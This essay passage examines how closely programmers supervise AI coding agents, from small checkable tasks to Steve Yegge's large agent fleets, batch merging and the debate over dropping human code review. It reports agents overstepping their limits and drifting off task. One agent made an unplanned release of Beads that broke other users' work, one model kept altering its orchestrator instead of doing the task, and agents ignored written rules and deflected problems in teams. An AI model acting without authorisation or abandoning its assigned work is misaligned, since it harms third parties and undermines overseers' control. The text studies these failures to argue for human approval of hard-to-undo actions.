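The advice is weakest for programmers who do not know the technology, because cardboard muffins look right. Luu, for example, did not consider himself qualified to write a test for the interface bug, and the video looked right. The risk may be acceptable for a weekend project. When more is at stake, the advice in the table relies partly on an AI examining the code to make up for what the programmer does not know, but that AI may also give a false report. The deep black-box testing therefore matters most, and a programmer can do some of it without reading any code, by using the software in its normal environment as Luu did.

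## How closely to watch an agent: from small tasks to fleets without human code review

Software can work well when someone tries it and still become harder to change. Kim discovered this with a tool he was building with AI to help write the book. One function, a block of code that normally does a single job, grew to three thousand lines, and Kim needed three days to rebuild the program. No single command caused the damage, so a backup or a permission prompt would not have prevented it. A count of lines written per day, like the one behind the book's claim about speed, does not show the days lost to such repairs.

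### How code becomes tangled

A model keeps no memory between turns, so the agent's software resends the conversation each time, along with the programmer's rules and any code the agent has opened. All of this has to fit in the context window, with room left for an answer. Kim and Yegge illustrate this with a window of 12,000 tokens. Tokens are the units in which models process text, and each is about three-quarters of a word. In another of their diagrams, the window is 90% full by the fourth turn.

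Today's context windows are many times larger, but projects are large too. At roughly ten tokens a line, Kim's function alone would have taken 30,000 tokens. When a window fills, agent software typically drops or summarises older material, and can lose an instruction in the process. This may be why Kim's agent ignored his explicit instruction about how to load a file. Or the model may have followed a method more common in its training data, which can happen even when the window is nearly empty.

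A lack of modules makes the problem worse. A module is a part of a program that the other parts use through a few fixed entry points, so an agent can change the inside without reading the rest. An agent might fix a module that saves drafts after reading two hundred lines, but in a three-thousand-line function, any line may affect any other. An agent that reads only some of the function may miss code that already does the job and write a duplicate. This makes the program longer, so the next agent sees a smaller share of it.

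In *someone still has to sign it*, Randall describes similar messes: files that keep growing, leftovers from earlier designs, and a helper function that duplicates one three directories away. In Randall's experience, written rules help a little, but agents don't keep following them throughout a long unattended run. Static analysis, in which a program inspects the code without running it, works far better. The program can reject any function over a hundred lines long, even if the agent has forgotten the rule.

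### Small tasks and three loops

In 2025, Kim and Yegge recommended giving agents small tasks with an end that somebody can check. For example, a programmer could ask an agent to "move the code that saves drafts into its own file and keep the existing tests passing" rather than to "improve the writing tool", which has no clear end. They also want programmers to watch more closely when the work is unfamiliar or a mistake would do a lot of harm. Yegge put this more casually in *Revenge of the junior developer*, a 2025 Sourcegraph post: "For production, you pay attention; for prototypes, you chill."

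The book sorts its practices into three loops, according to how long the work takes. Each loop has its own ways to prevent, detect and correct mistakes, including these:

| Loop | Prevent | Detect | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Inner** (seconds to minutes) | Keep tasks small and focused | Verify the agent's claims yourself | Fix the mistake or roll back |
| **Middle** (hours to days) | Give agents written rules | Look for agents getting in each other's way | Build one thin feature through the whole system to find what is broken |
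| **Outer** (weeks to months) | Keep the program small and modular | Build and test changes automatically | Recover good work after a bad merge |

Small tasks help because each additional step is another chance for a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all *n* steps succeed is 0.99^*n*, which is about 90% for 10 steps and 37% for 100.

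Dividing the 100 steps into ten tasks improves these odds only if each task is checked and only the failed ones are redone. If the checks catch every failure, the agent needs about 111 steps on average to finish the job, compared with about 273 if it had to restart the whole job after each failed run. Even if the checks miss one failed task in ten, the finished job is free of mistakes about 90% of the time.

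Real agents can do better than the formula, because they often notice error messages and fix their mistakes. They can also do worse, because their mistakes are not independent. An agent that misunderstands the request at step 3 may build the next 97 steps on that misunderstanding, and it may make more mistakes as its context window fills. So the numbers are a reason to check often, but they can't predict how a particular agent will do.

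### Why people stop watching

Frequent checking is tedious, and most checks find nothing wrong. Kim and Yegge compare working with agents to playing a slot machine "with infinite payout but also infinite loss potential", and call the work "strangely addictive". A slot machine's unpredictable payouts encourage people to keep playing. Similarly, a programmer who has just seen an agent finish a week's work in an hour will be tempted to start the next job instead of reading the diff.

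In an early 2026 conversation with the publisher Tim O'Reilly, Yegge described how this escalates. A programmer gets bored waiting for one agent and starts another, and before long has six. One of them is always finished and asking whether there is anything else to do, and the programmer keeps saying yes. Yegge said the work left him so drained that he napped every day. A tired person supervising six agents can't check each one as carefully as the book recommends.

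### From Gas Town to Wheelhouse

In October 2025, Kim and Yegge were still comparing vibe coding to a chainsaw, which makes its user more productive but requires discipline and vigilance. In January 2026, Yegge released Gas Town, an orchestrator that assigns work to many coding agents and coordinates them. With it he published eight levels of progress for programmers, who permanently stop using their code editor at the fifth.

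By March, Yegge was telling programmers to stop looking at code. "Code is a liquid," he told O'Reilly's audience, and compared reading it to parking in the middle of a Formula One race to inspect the engine. He still favored safeguards. His talk *From Vibe Code to Fleet Mode* (2026) introduced Gas City, a successor to Gas Town that uses versioned databases. These keep a history of their contents, so an owner can audit what a fleet of agents did and undo it.

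Gas Town itself soon failed. In *The Shape of Things to Come*, published in August, Yegge writes that it worked brilliantly with Anthropic's models up to Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 tended to do "just two more things" first, so it kept altering Gas Town and never got to the real work. Yegge mentions other problems too, and admits that he only used Gas Town to build itself. Still, if a new model can make an orchestrator unusable, the orchestrator's owner has to retest the whole system with every new model.

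Yegge replaced Gas Town with Wheelhouse, a private system that he uses to build Wyvern. He predicts in his essay that "by next year, human code review is completely done and gone". In code review, someone other than the author reads and approves a change. He expects human review to linger only for SOC 2, an audit of how companies protect customers' data.

### What replaced the human reader

Later that month, Yegge described his current system in *Fences, not Sandboxes* (2026). He runs 50 to 60 agents. Eighteen long-lived ones, all running Claude Fable 5, plan the work and manage fleets of cheaper models, which write code, review it and monitor the game. The agents have set up Wyvern to log everything and raise an alarm when something goes wrong. Yegge steps in when he notices Fable going off course, but says he doesn't have time to read all of each day's patch notes, the short summaries of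 the changes.

The agents also merge code before they know whether it works. Programmers usually rely on continuous integration, which automatically builds and tests each change, often before it is merged. Danjou's *Steve Yegge Deleted the Wrong Thing* quotes Yegge on why he stopped doing this. Wyvern takes about half an hour to build, so testing one commit at a time allows only 48 a day, and his agents produce around 175. He tried batches of ten, but the queue grew to 166 commits. Now he merges 120 to 150 at once and sends a swarm of agents to fix whatever breaks, a process he calls the "Land Rush".

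Even if 99% of commits are sound, a batch of 150 has only about a 22% chance of containing no faulty ones. Danjou accepts that Yegge could not test each commit separately, but argues that he has made repairs harder. By the time a test fails, the agent that wrote the faulty commit has finished and the record of what it was trying to do is gone, so the repair agents have to work that out from 150 mixed changes. Danjou would send each failure back to the agent that caused it, but concedes that no merge queue does this yet. He sells merge queues, so he has a commercial interest in this argument.

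This is a partial break with the book. Yegge still has agents test and review code, and he still corrects them when he sees something wrong. But he has largely stopped reading code, and much of the checking now happens after the merge. Under the book's testing scheme, checking only a program's behavior is enough when the risk is low and the programmer doesn't know the technology well. Yegge now works roughly this way on his own thirty-year-old game, which has paying customers.

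He reports good results. Wyvern used to go down for days at a time, and he now has agents watching it around the clock. The comparison overstates Wheelhouse's benefit, though, because he had stopped developing the game in 2022. Wheelhouse also shows signs of the problem Kim had with his function. It grew to about 600,000 lines in ten weeks, half the size of Wyvern's own code, and was still growing rapidly after a review by OpenAI's Sol model had recommended tightening it up.

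Checking afterwards works best when the owner can undo a mistake before it affects anyone else. Yegge writes that every morning, after running unsupervised overnight, Fable has made "at least one terrible decision". In August one of his agents, Bee, made an unplanned release of Beads, a task tracker for agents that other programmers also use. Yegge says the release "broke everyone". He could repair Beads, but its users had already lost time.

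Yegge still thinks that restrictions on what agents can do or see suit the weaker models. He expects these restrictions to hold back models like Fable by 2027, and he wants laws, rather than containment software, to govern these models. But adding rules can cause failures too. Software Engineering Daily's *Steve Yegge on Building Software Factories* (2026) lists agents that "lock themselves into rigid rules" among the problems he has run into.

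### Evidence for and against close supervision

Kim and Yegge expected agents to fall short of their promise only temporarily. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR rated each model by how long a human takes to do the tasks that the model can complete half the time. That length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code, it was a little under an hour.

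Models have since gone far beyond that, and Yegge's experience fits the trend. He spent months failing to get Opus to build a new Wyvern client, and then Fable built it quickly. But METR's main measure requires only a 50% success rate. When METR required 80%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's limit fell to tasks of about fifteen minutes. Someone who leaves agents alone overnight needs far better than 80%, so the ability to do longer tasks is not by itself a good reason to stop checking their work.

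The survey evidence supports keeping changes small. DORA, the Google research group, found in its 2024 survey that stability had fallen, and suggested this was because AI lets people make larger changes, which break more often. In DORA's 2025 report, AI adoption was associated with faster delivery, reversing the earlier slowdown, but still with less stability. These are correlations across many kinds of AI use, and few of the people surveyed can have worked as Yegge does now. Even so, merging 150 commits at once is a very large change.

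Yegge also relies on agents to check other agents. In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams of agents can act less safely than a single agent, largely because responsibility is spread across the team. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored or deflected problems. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but naming one agent as safety lead did. Yegge gives his senior agents named areas of responsibility, which may help for the same reason. Adding reviewers without clear duties probably would not help.

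### Should a person still review the code?

Human review was often poor before agents arrived. In *party of one for code review*, Kent Beck recalls changes that waited for days until busy reviewers skimmed them, and admits he approved some himself without really understanding them. Good testing may do better. Luu has seen a workflow with heavy testing and no review produce much higher quality than any review-based workflow he knows of. But that is only one workflow, and Luu spent a decade at a company with unusually strong testing, so most teams could not get the same result just by dropping review.

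Some defenders of review reply that finding bugs is only a small part of its value. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, quotes the programmer David Poll, who thinks reviewers answer the question "Should this be part of my product?" Fowler sees review mainly as a way to keep the code healthy. Tests alone can do neither job. Kim's function, for example, could have passed every test of its behaviour even at three thousand lines.

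*Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) points out that programmers also learned how a system fits together by reading each other's changes. Some teams already work without part of that knowledge. Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code, and *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that the Claude Code team says nobody has a complete mental picture of the code.

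Laycock (2026), in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, suggests that teams have been using code review to solve the wrong problems. Perhaps some of these jobs should be done outside review. For example, a team can decide whether it wants a feature before an agent writes it, and static analysis can catch an overly large function.

The practical difficulty is the volume of code to review. Osmani notes that reviewers once kept up because an experienced engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it, which is no longer true. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, finds support for this in a study by the economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, who analysed 445 million work records from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms. One response is to accept less code. *The final bottleneck*, a February 2026 essay, gives the example of Pi, an open-source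 project that automatically closes proposed changes from contributors who are not yet trusted. The essay also argues that review "cannot really be automated".

Martin (2026), in *Human PR Review Is Next*, expects line-by-line review to disappear and wants tests, guardrails and monitoring to replace it. Yet Martin also writes that "It isn't safe to stop reading code", and treats not reading it as a constraint to design around. Osmani (2026), in *The Code Nobody Reads*, argues that agents can do some of the reviewing, but that every change still needs some review and a person who owns the decision to ship it.

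Osmani's position is the most convincing of these, but it is hard to apply at Yegge's scale. A person approving all 175 of his daily commits in an eight-hour day would have less than three minutes for each, and would soon approve them without reading them, as Beck did. It makes more sense to require a person's approval only for the few actions that affect other people or are hard to undo, such as publishing a release, changing how customers pay or deleting data. Software that enforced such a rule would have stopped Bee.

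Yegge's forecast is probably right about the direction but too early. The hosts of a podcast by LinearB, a company that sells tools for measuring software teams, reached much the same view. They expect software to handle most reviews, with people examining changes in bulk or stepping in for particular cases. Yegge can move faster than most companies because he is the only human working on Wyvern's code. Danjou points out that a broken main branch does Yegge little harm but would stop the work of any team that depended on it.
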